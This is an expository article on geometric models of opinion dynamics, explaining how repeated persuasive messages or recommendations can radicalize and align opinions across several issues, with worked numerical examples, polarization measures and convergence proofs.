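# How repeated persuasion and recommendation can polarize opinions on several issues at once

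## Opinions on several issues, and two ways they polarize

Opinion dynamics is the mathematical study of how views change in a population as people influence one another and take in messages from outside. Most models track one issue. A family of models that began in 2019 tracks several issues at once and exposes everyone to a stream of advertisements, campaign messages or recommended items. In many versions, the population ends up in two camps that disagree about every issue. This can happen even if the sender only wanted to sell a product.

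The models address why people's opinions on unrelated issues line up. A person's view on whether a state should make guns harder to buy gives her no reason to believe or doubt that burning fossil fuels warms the planet, yet in the United States views on the two tend to go together. In the Pew Research Center survey behind AllSides' *Amid a Series of Mass Shootings in the U.S., Gun Policy Remains* (2021), 81 percent of Democrats and 20 percent of Republicans wanted stricter gun laws. About 75 percent of Democrats and 21 percent of Republicans believe that human activity is warming the planet, according to NCSE's *The latest Pew Research Center survey on climate change* (2026). These figures measure the link between each issue and party, which Baldassarri and Gelman call issue partisanship in *Partisans without Constraint* (2008). They distinguish it from how well a person's view on one issue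 predicts her view on another. In US surveys from 1972 to 2004, they found that issue partisanship had grown while the link between issues had hardly changed, though the Niskanen Center's *The American Public's Growing Ideological Sophistication* describes a later rise in the link between issues.

The relationship between social and economic views varies widely across countries, which is evidence against the idea that some views naturally belong together. Ibrahim, Omari and Kaufman (2026), in *Multidimensional Political Attitudes and Polarization Across 141 Countries*, placed 1.14 million survey respondents on common scales and measured the correlation between social liberalism and left-wing economic views. It was +0.70 in the United States, but close to zero (-0.015) in the median of the 83 countries with enough data. In Austria it was -0.47, meaning that social conservatives there tend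 to be on the economic left. The economic scale is the weakest of the study's four, since for many countries it relies on a single question about redistribution. The study also found little support for the explanation that voters copy the combinations of views their parties offer. Across 80 countries, the distance between parties had almost no relation to how strongly the public's views were correlated, though a weak link could go undetected in a sample of that size. Even Americans' views are only loosely bundled. Kiley, Oliphant and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red vs. Blue*, sorted US adults into nine groups by their values, and the four consistently ideological groups together make up 38 percent of the public.

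The bundles of opinions people hold differ from place to place. Hązła, Jin and colleagues (2019) proposed in *A Geometric Model of Opinion Polarization* that ordinary persuasion could produce these bundles.

### Opinions and messages as arrows

The model represents a person's opinions on two issues, such as gun laws and climate policy, as two numbers, one for each issue. A positive number means that the person wants more regulation, and a negative number means less. The pair is the person's *opinion vector*; for ten issues, the vector would have ten numbers. Every opinion vector has length 1, meaning that the squares of its entries add up to 1, so with two issues every vector lies on a circle of radius 1. A *message*, which Hązła and colleagues call an intervention, is a vector of the same kind that represents the stances expressed in an advertisement, campaign or news item.

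A person's agreement with a message is the *inner product* of their two vectors, which is the sum of the products of matching entries. For vectors of length 1, this equals the cosine of the angle between them. It ranges from 1 when the vectors point the same way, through 0 when they are at right angles, to -1 when they point in opposite directions.

Suppose a campaign sends out the message (0.6, 0.8), which favours stricter gun laws and, more strongly, stricter climate policy. Ana's opinion is (0.8, 0.6), so her inner product with the message is 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, close to full agreement. Ben's opinion is (0.6, -0.8). He favours stricter gun laws but opposes stricter climate policy more strongly, and his inner product is 0.36 - 0.64 = -0.28. Carla, at (0.8, -0.6), takes the same sides as Ben but feels more strongly about gun laws than climate policy, and her inner product is 0.48 - 0.48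 = 0.

Under the model's behavioural rule, *biased assimilation*, people move towards a message they agree with on balance and away from one they disagree with on balance. Ana therefore moves towards (0.6, 0.8), Ben towards the opposite point (-0.6, -0.8), and Carla does not move. How far each person moves depends on the inner product and on the step size η, which sets how strongly a single message affects people.

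Ben agreed with the campaign about guns, but its message combined both issues, and his objection to the climate half outweighed his sympathy for the gun half. As his opinion moves around the circle, his support for gun laws shrinks along with his support for climate policy, even though nobody has given him an argument against gun laws. If the campaign continues, he will end up opposing both while Ana goes on supporting both, and a later observer will find that views on guns predict views on climate.

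The same arithmetic applies if one entry stands for a product. Hązła and colleagues imagine a population in which people who like electric cars already lean liberal, perhaps because early advertisements used the obvious connection with climate change. A later advertiser can exploit this by showing a gay couple driving to their wedding in an electric car. Firearm makers can use patriotism in the same way. Each campaign wins over some customers, puts off others, and strengthens the link between the product and a set of political values.

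Hązła and colleagues deliberately leave some features of real issues out of their basic model. Some issues are connected (someone who favours renewable energy will probably favour recycling), and nearly everyone agrees on others, such as whether murder is wrong. The basic model lets a sender combine any issues and includes no unifying ones. They acknowledge that real advertisers use unifying values all the time, but reply that divisive topics will sometimes be the more attractive choice and that the model concerns those cases.

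The term biased assimilation comes from psychology, where it has a weaker meaning. According to Dandekar, Goel and Lee in *Biased Assimilation, Homophily and the Dynamics of Polarization* (2012), Lord and colleagues used it in 1979 for people with strong opinions who accept confirming evidence at face value, criticize the rest, and become more convinced after seeing mixed evidence. Such a person may not change their opinion after reading a hostile article, whereas Ben moves away from the opposing view. The geometric rule includes both reactions, but Starnini, Baumann and colleagues treat them as different mechanisms in *Opinion dynamics* (2026), a review of the field. They list biased assimilation among the reasons why a message from someone similar carries more weight, and recoil under "distancing", also known as the boomerang effect.

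Polarization may not require people to move away from hostile messages as strongly as they move toward friendly ones. In *Inevitability of Polarization in Geometric Opinion Exchange*, Alidou, Baligács and colleagues (2024) simulated a version of the model in which people influence each other in pairs and attraction is nine times as strong as repulsion. They ran the simulation 1,000 times, each time starting 100 people at random positions on four issues. Two opposed groups still formed, typically of about equal size. This result comes from simulations, not a proof, and the simulations still included some repulsion.

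### The budget

Hązła and colleagues describe the fixed length of 1 as a "budget of importance". Someone who cares only about guns and not about the climate has the vector (1, 0). Someone who divides their concern evenly has 0.71 on each of two issues, 0.5 on each of four, or 0.1 on each of a hundred. When one entry grows in size, at least one other has to shrink. Alidou, Baligács and Hązła (2025), in *Geometric opinion exchange polarizes in every dimension*, call it a budget of attention instead and point out that nobody can hold extreme opinions on all topics.

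Whether that is reasonable depends on what the size of an entry means, which Hązła and colleagues concede is somewhat ambiguous. It could be the strength of the opinion, the person's confidence in it, or the importance of the issue to the person compared with other issues. They cite psychological research suggesting that interest in an issue and extremity on it tend to rise together, in which case one number could represent several of these things. But they can still differ, since a person may be quite sure that climate policy is too lax and hardly ever think about it. The vector also does not distinguish between a moderate, someone undecided, and someone bored by the subject, any of whom might have an entry near zero.

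A budget makes sense if it represents how important each issue is to a person, since attention to one issue comes at the expense of others, but it seems wrong if it represents how extreme the person's opinions are. A person can take extreme positions on ten issues at once, and Kiley and colleagues describe a group of Americans, the Leftward Progressives, who hold very progressive views across issues.

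Simulations suggest that fixing the length of opinion vectors affects the results less than one might fear. Hązła and colleagues tried other definitions of length, including one in which a vector's length is its largest entry, so a person can be at the maximum on every issue at once. The population behaved in much the same way under that definition. Their theorems also carry over when each person has a different fixed length, provided the lengths stay between some lower and upper bound. They also sketch, but do not work out, a variant that adds an entry for unused budget, so that the model can represent people with no firm opinion on any issue.

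### Radicalization and alignment

"Polarization" covers at least two changes that can happen separately. In *issue radicalization*, opinions on a single issue split into opposed extremes. In *issue alignment*, opinions on different issues become more correlated, so that a person's stance on one issue predicts their stance on others.

Baldassarri and Gelman give a non-political example. Half of a population prefers green and half prefers yellow; half prefers circles and half prefers triangles. If the two tastes are independent, a quarter of the people hold each combination, and someone who disagrees with you about colour has an even chance of sharing your taste in shapes. If the tastes line up perfectly, half the population prefers green and circles, the other half prefers yellow and triangles, and people from different halves agree on neither colour nor shape. Separate surveys about colour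 and shape would give the same results in both cases.

With graded opinions too, alignment between issues can divide a society in which nobody has become more extreme on any issue. Suppose people hold positions on four issues, each following a standard normal distribution. As the correlation between every pair of issues rises from 0 to 1, the distribution on each issue stays the same, but the variance of people's average positions across the four rises from 0.25 to 1. If people are sorted into two clusters by the sign of their average, the typical distance within a cluster falls and the typical distance between clusters grows as the correlation rises.

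Baldassarri and Gelman consider alignment more dangerous than radicalization, drawing on the pluralist tradition in political science. On that view, a society holds together when its conflicts cross-cut. If my opponent on taxes is my ally on schools, we both have reason not to treat each other as enemies. Alignment removes this cross-cutting. Dandekar and colleagues put more emphasis on radicalization, which they judged the more common of the two from the evidence up to 2012. They built their measure of disagreement to capture radicalization, and they acknowledge that it partly misses alignment.

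Extremity and alignment need not occur in the same places either. Across the 83 countries where Ibrahim and colleagues could compute both measures, the rank correlation between the spread of opinion on social questions and the alignment of social with economic views was only +0.28. Starnini and colleagues use the term "hyperpolarization" for cases where extremity and alignment occur together.

*Affective polarization* is dislike of the other political side, as distinct from disagreement over policy. Two neighbours may differ on every issue and still get on well, and supporters of two parties with nearly the same programme may detest each other. Ibrahim and colleagues warn that their surveys don't measure this dislike. Opinion vectors don't include it either, so theorems about them don't establish anything about hostility.

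### Putting a number on it

Hązła and colleagues offer a measure that separates radicalization from alignment. Let $S$ be a population of $n$ opinions. For a single issue $i$, divide the population into two camps, $A$ and everyone else. For every pair of people from different camps, square the difference between their positions on that issue. Add up the squares, choose the camps that make this total as large as possible, and divide by $n^2$:

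$$\rho_i(S)=\max_{A}\;\sum_{x\in A}\,\sum_{y\notin A}\frac{(x_i-y_i)^2}{n^2}$$

For all issues together, replace the difference on one issue by the distance between the whole vectors:

$$\rho(S)=\max_{A}\;\sum_{x\in A}\,\sum_{y\notin A}\frac{\lVert x-y\rVert^2}{n^2}$$

A squared distance is the sum of the squared differences on the separate issues, which gives two bounds on the overall figure $\rho$. This figure is at least as large as the largest single-issue figure, because we can use the best camps for that issue, and the other issues can only add to the total. It is at most the sum of the single-issue figures, because the sum uses the best camps for each issue separately, whereas $\rho$ uses one division for all of them. The overall figure equals the sum when a single division is best on every issue, so the gap between them measures how far the issues are from dividing people along the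 same lines.

In the first example, half the population is at some point $u$ and half at $-u$. There are $n^2/4$ pairs across the camps, each at squared distance 4, so $\rho = 1$. On issue $i$ alone the value is $u_i^2$, and these values also add up to 1, so the upper bound is met exactly.

If the population is spread evenly over the corners of a hypercube, the generalization of a square or a cube to $d$ dimensions, each person has $+1/\sqrt{d}$ or $-1/\sqrt{d}$ on every issue, and every combination of signs is equally common. On each issue half the population stands at one end and half at the other, which gives $\rho_i = 1/d$ and a sum of 1. These values are the same as for two opposed camps that weight all issues equally. But the best single division separates the hypercube population along only one issue. Every pair of people from opposite sides disagrees on that issue, but half of these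 pairs agree on each of the remaining $d-1$ issues, which gives $\rho = \tfrac12 + \tfrac{1}{2d}$.

This is easy to check by hand with two issues and 100 people. If 25 people are at each corner of the square and we split them into two groups by their view on guns, there are 2,500 pairs with one person from each group. Half of these pairs differ only on guns, at squared distance 2, and half differ on both issues, at squared distance 4. The squared distances add up to 7,500, and dividing by 10,000 gives 0.75.

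| Number of issues | $\rho_i$ on each issue, both populations | $\rho$, two opposed camps | $\rho$, hypercube corners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.625 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.55 |

In the hypercube population, two people picked at random agree on about half of the issues, no matter how many issues there are. The population is radicalized but not aligned at all.

Since every vector has length 1, people cannot cluster in the moderate middle, and a population spread evenly round the circle already scores about 0.70 on this measure, not far below the score for the four corners. The score falls as camps become unequal, so two exactly opposite camps with 90 and 10 percent of the people score only 0.36, and it reaches 0 at consensus. Hązła and colleagues do not rely on the measure much. In many of their results all opinions converge to two opposite points, which can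 be recognized without an index.

### Why averaging does not do it

Older models of opinion change draw opinions together. In DeGroot's 1974 model, each person in a social network repeatedly replaces their opinion with a weighted average of their own and their neighbours' opinions. An average never lies outside the range of the numbers that went into it, so opinions that start between 0.2 and 0.9 stay there. Under natural assumptions, they all converge to a single value. Friedkin and Johnsen changed the rule in 1990 so that a person's initial opinion keeps influencing the later ones. The result is lasting disagreement, which is more realistic, but it is only what remains of the differences people started with.

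Dandekar and colleagues proved a sharper result for DeGroot's rule. They squared the difference in opinion between each pair of neighbours, weighted it by the strength of the tie, and added up the results over the network. No round of averaging can raise this total, even if people associate almost exclusively with people like themselves. The researchers also point out that disagreement across all pairs of people, not just neighbours, can rise for a while for some choices of weights. Moderates with strong ties to one extreme or the other can drift outwards and leave the centre empty, but they cannot move past the initial extremes.

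Dandekar and colleagues added biased assimilation to the averaging rule to make opinions diverge. Opinions in their model run from 0 to 1 on one issue, and a bias parameter $b$ sets how much extra weight each person gives to whatever supports the side they already favour. With $b = 0$ the rule is DeGroot's. With $b$ above 1, a person who faces an exactly balanced stream of views ends at 1 if they began above one half, and at 0 if they began below. The model explained radicalization on a single issue by 2012, but it did not explain alignment across issues. Hązła and colleagues note that in Baldassarri and Bearman's earlier model, which included several issues, polarization on one typically failed to spread to the others.

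Hązła and colleagues released their own model as a preprint in 2019 and published the journal version in *Mathematics of Operations Research* in 2024. They applied biased assimilation to opinions on a sphere instead of a line, so that a person reacts to the whole message rather than to each issue separately. They also removed the social network, so people do not talk to each other and everyone receives the same broadcasts. In *Polarization in Geometric Opinion Dynamics* (2021), Gaitonde, Kleinberg and Tardos judged the classical models poorly equipped to study polarization and generalized the geometric one. Alidou and colleagues (2024) tested whether the broadcasts were responsible for the division by removing them and letting people influence each other in random pairs. They proved that with two issues, opinions still converge to a single point or a pair of opposite points, unless the population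 starts out in groups at exact right angles to each other. Alidou and colleagues (2025) extended the proof to any number of issues.

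## How one repeated message splits a population

In the model of Hązła and colleagues, a message changes an opinion in two steps. A person with opinion vector $u$ who receives message $v$ first adds a multiple of $v$ to their opinion, then rescales the result to length 1:

$$w = u + \eta\,\langle u,v\rangle\,v, \qquad u' = \frac{w}{\lVert w\rVert}$$

Here $\langle u,v\rangle$ is the inner product, $\lVert w\rVert$ is the length of $w$, and $\eta$ is the positive step size. Someone who agrees with the message on balance adds some of $v$ to their opinion, and someone who disagrees subtracts some. Hązła and colleagues often set $\eta = 1$ to simplify the arithmetic, and smaller values represent less persuasive campaigns.

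Ben starts at (0.6, -0.8), and his inner product with the message (0.6, 0.8) is -0.28. With $\eta = 1$, the first message changes his opinion by -0.28 times the message, to (0.432, -1.024), which rescales to about (0.39, -0.92). The second message brings his support for gun laws close to zero, and the third turns it into opposition.

### Why repetition leads to two points

To follow many repetitions, split the opinion into a part along the message and a part at right angles to it:

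$$u = a\,v + r, \qquad a = \langle u,v\rangle$$

The first step of the update adds $\eta a v$. The part along the message therefore grows by the factor $1+\eta$, and the part at right angles stays as it was:

$$w = (1+\eta)\,a\,v + r$$

Rescaling multiplies both parts by the same number and so does not affect their ratio. The length of $r$ divided by the size of $a$ is the tangent of the angle $\theta$ between the opinion and $v$ or, for someone who disagrees, between the opinion and $-v$. Each message divides this tangent by $1+\eta$, so after $t$ copies of the message

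$$\tan\theta_t = \frac{\tan\theta_0}{(1+\eta)^t}$$

The tangent goes to zero, so the angle does too. The sign of $a$ never changes, because the update only multiplies $a$ by positive numbers. Everyone who starts out agreeing with the message on balance therefore converges to $v$, and everyone who starts out disagreeing converges to $-v$. Only a person whose inner product with the message is exactly zero doesn't move. This argument holds for any number of issues.

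The step size $\eta$ affects only the pace. With $\eta = 1$, five messages divide the tangent by 32. The same reduction takes 37 messages with $\eta = 0.1$ and 349 with $\eta = 0.01$.

Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, derived the same law for a recommender that keeps showing a user one item. Their Proposition 1 contains a misprint. As printed, it implies that each message divides the tangent by only $\sqrt{1+\eta}$, whereas their proof gives the full factor $1+\eta$. They also work out exactly where a person stands after $t$ messages. Up to rescaling, the opinion is

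$$\gamma_t\,u_0 + (1-\gamma_t)\,a_0\,v, \qquad \gamma_t = (1+\eta)^{-t}$$

where $u_0$ is the original opinion and $a_0$ its inner product with the message. This is a weighted average of the original opinion and its projection onto the line through $v$ and $-v$. After five messages with $\eta = 1$, the original opinion has a weight of 1/32.

People may respond less to the hundredth message than to the first. Dean and Morgenstern allow for this with step sizes that shrink over time, such as 1, then 1/2, then 1/3. With these step sizes, $t$ messages divide the tangent by $t+1$, so a tenfold reduction takes nine messages. People still reach the two end points, but much more slowly. If their sensitivity fell fast enough, they would stop partway. For example, if the step size started at 1 and halved with every message, the messages could never divide the tangent by more than about 4.8 in total.

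How far a message turns someone's opinion depends on the angle between the two. Someone who is nearly neutral toward the message barely moves, and someone who already agrees with it has little distance left to move. With $\eta = 1$, the largest movement is about 19 degrees, for an opinion about 55 degrees from the message.

### An advertisement for a new product

Hązła and colleagues illustrate the rule with an advertiser who is launching a product. There are 500 people with opinions on three existing issues, spread at random over a sphere. The fourth entry of each opinion vector is for the product, and it starts at zero for everyone. The advertiser repeats the message

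$$v = \left(\tfrac{\sqrt7}{4},\,0,\,0,\,\tfrac34\right) \approx (0.66,\,0,\,0,\,0.75)$$

with $\eta = 1$. The message ties the product to the first issue and leaves out the other two.

Suppose the product is an electric car and the three issues are climate policy, gun laws and taxes. Dana, at (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0), wants stricter climate policy and, more strongly, stricter gun laws. Emil, at (-0.6, 0.8, 0, 0), agrees with her about guns but wants looser climate policy. Neither has a view on taxes or the car. The inner product of their opinions is 0.64 - 0.36 = 0.28, so on balance they agree.

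Dana's inner product with the advertisement is 0.6 × 0.66, or about 0.40, and Emil's is about -0.40, so the first advertisement moves her towards the car and him away from it. In the table, the upper sign is for Dana and the lower sign is for Emil. The angle is between Dana's opinion and $v$, and between Emil's opinion and $-v$.

| Advertisements seen | Climate policy | Gun laws (both) | Car | Angle | Inner product of Dana and Emil |
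|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ±0.60 | 0.80 | 0 | 67° | 0.28 |
| 1 | ±0.71 | 0.66 | ±0.25 | 49° | -0.13 |
| 2 | ±0.76 | 0.44 | ±0.49 | 30° | -0.62 |
| 3 | ±0.74 | 0.24 | ±0.63 | 16° | -0.88 |
| 4 | ±0.71 | 0.12 | ±0.70 | 8° | -0.97 |
| 5 | ±0.69 | 0.06 | ±0.72 | 4° | -0.99 |

Dana and Emil agree on balance at first, but seeing the advertisement once is enough to make them disagree. After seeing it five times, they hold almost exactly opposite opinions. Even their agreement on gun laws, the subject they had agreed on, has shrunk to almost nothing, though the advertisement never mentioned it.

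Their views on climate policy grow stronger at first and then weaken a little, because the entry for the car takes up a growing share of a vector whose length is fixed. Dana's entry for climate policy settles at 0.66, slightly above her initial 0.60.

Nobody has a view of the car at the start, so which camp a person joins depends only on the sign of their climate entry. Roughly half of the 500 end up liking the car and half disliking it. People who care little about climate policy take longest to get there. By the tangent law, about 74 percent of a population like this one is within 10 degrees of $v$ or $-v$ after five advertisements, and more than 99 percent after ten.

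*Polarization in Geometric Opinion Dynamics* includes a variant without this delay, in which people react to whether they agree with a message but not to how strongly. With $\eta = 1$, the first message moves a person who barely agrees with it from nearly 90 degrees away to about 45. The two end points are the same as with the delay.

### Which issues polarize

When half the people are at $v$ and half are at $-v$, the polarization score $\rho_i$ of each issue is the square of its entry in $v$. At the start, each person's position on an existing issue is equally likely to be anywhere between -1 and 1, which gives a score of 7/24, or about 0.29.

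| | Before | In the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Climate policy (linked to the car) | 0.29 | 0.44 |
| Gun laws | 0.29 | 0 |
| Taxes | 0.29 | 0 |
| Car | 0 | 0.56 |
| Sum of the four | 0.875 | 1 |
| All issues together ($\rho$) | 0.625 | 1 |

Hązła and colleagues write that the advertisement polarizes opinions on the first three entries as well as on the product. When each issue is measured separately, this is true of only the first of those three. Division over gun laws and taxes disappears because those entries shrink to zero for everyone. The sum of the scores rises only slightly, from 0.875 to 1. The overall score rises more, until it equals the sum, so the advertisement mostly produces issue alignment, in which people who disagreed along several different lines come to disagree along one.

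The two zeros are plausible if an entry stands for importance, since a long campaign about cars and the climate could draw attention away from gun laws. If an entry stands for extremity, the model implies that car advertisements turn people with firm views on guns into moderates, which is hard to believe. The long-run score for the car is also too high to take literally, since it would mean the car matters more to people than all their politics combined. The first few rows of the table for Dana and Emil are a better guide than the limit to what an advertisement might do.

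Repetition divides people only if they start on both sides of the message. If a fraction $p$ of the population agrees with it at the start, every long-run score is multiplied by $4p(1-p)$. A 70 to 30 split reduces the scores by 16 percent, and if everyone agrees at the start, they reach consensus. If the advertiser had tied the car to stricter gun laws, which Dana and Emil both support, their inner product would have risen from 0.28 to 0.61 after one advertisement and to more than 0.99 after five.

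### Opposite messages with the same effect

Reversing every entry of a message makes no difference in this model. If $-v$ replaces $v$, the inner product changes sign, the vector it multiplies changes sign too, and the two minus signs cancel:

$$\langle u,-v\rangle\,(-v) = \langle u,v\rangle\,v$$

*Polarization in Geometric Opinion Dynamics* calls this property sign-invariance. It means a rival campaign against both the car and climate policy would help the original advertiser. Dana would move away from the rival message and closer to the car, while Emil would move towards the rival message.

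Hązła and colleagues admit that this may look like a "cynical assumption about human nature" but argue that it is not entirely wrong. They cite a 2018 experiment by Christopher Bail and colleagues, in which social media users who followed accounts with opposing views tended to keep their own opinions, often in a more extreme form. They add that platforms can polarize people by banning certain statements or distancing themselves from such statements. They acknowledge, however, that their model does not fit research in which contact with conflicting views reduced polarization.

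They add that the symmetry holds only when a message reverses every entry. A rival who supports climate policy and attacks the car sends (0.66, 0, 0, -0.75), which has a different effect. If that were the first campaign anyone saw, Dana would come to dislike the car and Emil to like it.

The experiment they cite supports the idea that people can recoil from opposing views. It does not show that the recoil is as strong as the attraction to friendly views, as exact symmetry requires. For a single repeated message, unequal strengths change how fast each side moves, but not who is in each camp or where the camps end up. Alidou and colleagues gave attraction and repulsion separate step sizes in their model of people influencing each other. If listeners to a broadcast react in the same way, each side follows the tangent law at its own pace. With step sizes of 0.9 for attraction and 0.1 for repulsion,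 each message divides the tangent by 1.9 for people who agree and by 1.1 for people who disagree, so opponents need nearly seven times as many messages to get equally close to their end point. When people influence each other, how large the two groups will be under unequal strengths is still an open problem, according to Alidou and colleagues.

Two opposing camps form only if people who disagree with the message move away from it. If they ignore it, supporters gather at $v$ while opponents remain as varied as before. If each message reduces their disagreement by a small fraction, they drift towards an inner product of zero, and no opposing camp forms. Experiments on persuasion can test which of these reactions is closest to how people behave.

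### Winning over people who disagree

A related objection is that direct persuasion is impossible in the model, although people sometimes buy things and vote for candidates they disliked at first. The sign of a person's inner product with a repeated message never changes, so the advertisement can never persuade Emil to buy the car, and each showing makes him like it less.

Hązła and colleagues reply that a persuader can still reach such a person indirectly, with messages on other subjects. They believe that much persuasion, perhaps all of it, works this way. A persuader convinces someone that a thing is good by comparing it with something they both already consider good.

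The advertiser could persuade Emil in this way through gun laws. Suppose Emil first sees the message (0, 0.66, 0, 0.75), which ties the car to stricter gun laws. He agrees with it, and after two showings he is at about (-0.26, 0.81, 0, 0.52). He still wants looser climate policy, but he now likes the car. His inner product with the original advertisement has risen from -0.40 to about 0.22, so that advertisement now attracts him. If the advertiser then keeps repeating that advertisement, Emil ends at $v$, in favour of both the car and stricter climate policy.

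The reply answers the charge that the model leaves no room for changing minds, but it relies on the strong assumption that liking a car changes someone's opinion of climate policy, without any argument about the climate itself. In a more cautious model, Emil might buy the car and keep his opinion of climate policy. The reply also does not cover someone who changes their mind because of a good argument about the disputed issue itself.

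### What the fixed length changes

If people added the multiple of the message without rescaling their opinions, then after five advertisements Dana would be at about (8.7, 0.8, 0, 9.2) and Emil at (-8.7, 0.8, 0, -9.2). Their opinions would point in the same directions as with rescaling, so the angle between them would be the same, but both would still support stricter gun laws as much as they did at the start. Adding the message therefore increases their division over the climate and the car, while rescaling, which assumes that people have a fixed budget, makes their agreement on guns disappear.

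In the simulations of Hązła and colleagues, it made little difference whether length meant the usual length, the largest entry or the sum of the sizes of the entries. For a single repeated message, this is because rescaling an opinion by a positive number does not change its direction, so the definition of length affects directions only through the size of the message. With $\eta = 1$, each car advertisement would divide the tangent by about 2.8 under the largest-entry definition and by about 1.5 under the sum, instead of by 2, but the two camps would be the same.

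People with different fixed lengths also differ only in how fast they move. In Hązła and colleagues' version of the rule for this case, a message divides the tangent of a person with length $z$ by $1+\eta/z$. With $\eta = 1$, it divides the tangent by 1.5 for someone of length 2 and by 3 for someone of length one half. If length stands for the overall strength of a person's opinions, people with strong opinions move more slowly but end up in the same direction as everyone else on their side.

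### The same broadcast for everyone

The basic model gives every person the same messages and the same step size. Hązła and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves out unequal exposure, unequal effects, and every influence other than the messages. They list extensions for future work, including step sizes that vary between people, targeting of subgroups, random changes of opinion, and newcomers who replace part of the population.

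When one message is repeated, differences in exposure and sensitivity affect how fast people's opinions move, but not which side they end up on. Someone who misses two of the five advertisements has their tangent divided by 8 instead of 32, and someone with a smaller step size also moves more slowly. Someone who never sees the advertisement keeps their old opinion. Targeting can change the outcome because people who receive different messages no longer share the same two end points.

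With a single message, the initial spread of opinions changes the sizes of the two camps but not the two points where they end up. Hązła and colleagues often start from a uniform spread because it can be seen as the most diverse population possible, so polarization from there suggests a general tendency.

Random changes in opinion and newcomers would weaken the result further. Between messages, a person close to neutral could drift across the dividing line and then head for the opposite end. Newcomers arrive with opinions that the campaign has not shaped. Suppose that after each car advertisement, people with random opinions replace a randomly chosen tenth of the population. By the tangent law, the share of the population within 10 degrees of either end point would then level off at about 60 percent, rather than approaching 100 percent as it does without turnover.

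## Aligned, orthogonal and random messages

Audiences usually hear several different messages. For example, a car maker and a political campaign may advertise in the same weeks without coordinating. The combined effect of the messages depends on the inner product between them. Two messages are *aligned* if their inner product is far from zero, whether positive or negative, and *orthogonal*, or at right angles, if it is exactly zero.

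### Two campaigns that overlap

Hązła and colleagues consider two senders with fixed messages $v$ and $v'$. At each step, a coin toss decides which message everyone hears. Suppose the inner product of the messages is positive, so the angle between them is less than 90 degrees. The *cone* between them is the set of opinions that are sums of positive multiples of $v$ and $v'$. With two issues, it is the arc of the circle from one message to the other. Hązła and colleagues proved that, with probability 1, each person's opinion approaches either this cone or the opposite one, between $-v$ and $-v'$. The only exceptions are people whose opinion has zero inner product with both messages, because neither message moves them.

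The proof starts from the plane that contains both messages. Each message adds only a component within this plane, so rescaling shrinks the part of the opinion that lies outside it. Once an opinion is in a cone, it stays there. Someone between $v$ and $v'$ agrees with both, so either message moves them to another point between the two. A long enough run of one message brings anyone outside the cones close to that message or its opposite, and showing them the other message once then takes them inside. Repeated coin tosses eventually produce a run of any given length, so everyone eventually enters a cone.

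Which one can depend on luck. Let $v$ be a campaign for stricter gun laws alone, at 0 degrees on the circle, and let $v'$ be a campaign that supports stricter gun laws and stricter climate policy equally, at 45 degrees. Farah is at 110 degrees, or about (-0.34, 0.94), so she strongly favours stricter climate policy and mildly opposes stricter gun laws. She disagrees with the gun campaign but agrees on balance with the combined one.

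With $\eta = 1$, two showings of the gun campaign move her to 126 degrees and then to 146. There she disagrees with both messages, so every later message moves her towards the cone between 180 and 225 degrees, where people oppose stricter gun laws and do not support stricter climate policy. If she hears the combined campaign twice instead, she moves to 92 degrees and then to 73, where she agrees with both messages and heads for the cone between 0 and 45 degrees. One showing of each leaves her undecided, at 94 or 118 degrees depending on the order. When longer sequences of messages are included, she has about a 57 percent chance of joining the people who support stricter gun laws.

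Everyone hears the same random sequence of messages, so people who start with the same opinions end up in the same camp. A different run of coin tosses could have put all of them in the other camp.

The theorem leaves open whether people in the same cone come to agree with each other, since a cone can be almost 90 degrees wide. A second theorem by Hązła and colleagues settles this when the messages are close enough together:

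$$\langle v,v'\rangle > \frac{1}{\sqrt{2+\eta}}$$

In that case there is *strong polarization*, meaning that with probability 1 every pair of opinions converges to being equal or exactly opposite. The exception is a pair in which one person started at right angles to both messages. For $\eta = 1$ the threshold is about 0.58, so the messages must be less than about 55 degrees apart. An inner product of 0.71 is enough for any step size.

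The threshold comes from the tangent law, $\tan\alpha' = \tan\alpha/(1+\eta)$, where $\alpha$ and $\alpha'$ are the angles between an opinion and a message before and after the person hears it. Differentiating shows how the message changes a small gap between two people:

$$\frac{d\alpha'}{d\alpha} = \frac{1+\eta}{(1+\eta)^2\cos^2\alpha+\sin^2\alpha}$$

This ratio is below 1, meaning that the gap shrinks, exactly when $\cos\alpha$ is above $1/\sqrt{2+\eta}$. The gap then shrinks because the person further from the message moves more. In Farah's example the two messages are 45 degrees apart and the ratio lies between 0.5 and 0.8, so each message from either campaign cuts the gap between two people in the same cone by 20 to 50 percent.

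People's opinions settle relative to one another, but the camps themselves never stop moving. Every gun message pulls one camp towards 0 degrees and every combined message pulls it back towards 45, while the other camp makes the same moves on the opposite side.

### Below the threshold

If the messages are further apart, a message can push people in the same camp away from each other. Two people at 70 and 80 degrees from a message are 10 degrees apart, but with $\eta = 1$ they move to 54 and 71 degrees after hearing it, a gap of about 17 degrees. The proof by Hązła and colleagues does not apply here because it relies on every message narrowing the gap. In their simulations, people in the same camp still converged at other nonzero inner products, but Hązła and colleagues did not prove this.

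A theorem from another field appears to fill this gap. Before rescaling, a message stretches the space of opinions along one direction by the factor $1+\eta$, so it multiplies every area in the plane of the two messages by $1+\eta$. The area of the parallelogram spanned by two opinions is the product of their lengths and the sine of the angle between them. If we rescale only at the end, after $t$ messages have stretched two opinions in this plane to lengths $L_t$ and $L'_t$, we get

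$$\sin\alpha_t = \frac{(1+\eta)^t\,\sin\alpha_0}{L_t\,L'_t}$$

The two people become identical or opposite if the product of the lengths grows faster than $(1+\eta)^t$. Furstenberg's theorem, as stated in *Parametric Furstenberg Theorem on Random Products of SL(2, R) matrices* (Gorodetski and Kleptsyn, 2018), guarantees this kind of growth for long products of random stretches under two conditions. First, the stretches must be able to build up without limit, which happens here when a message is repeated. Second, there must be no finite set of lines through the origin that every message maps onto itself.

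Repeating a message turns every line towards it, never back to an earlier position, except for the line along the message and the line at right angles to it, which stay fixed. Two different messages can leave the same line fixed only if they are parallel or orthogonal. In every other case Furstenberg's theorem applies, so a typical stretched opinion is longer than $(1+\eta)^{t/2}$ by a factor that grows exponentially.

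*A Short Course on One-Dimensional Random Schrödinger Operators* (Damanik, 2011), which is about quantum particles in random surroundings, explains that one direction is an exception to this growth. But that direction depends on the whole random sequence of messages, and a given person has zero probability of starting in it. Any part of an opinion outside the plane keeps its length, so it becomes negligible after rescaling. Strong polarization should therefore follow for every inner product other than zero. This conclusion is deduced from the mathematics of random matrices, which neither work applies to opinions.

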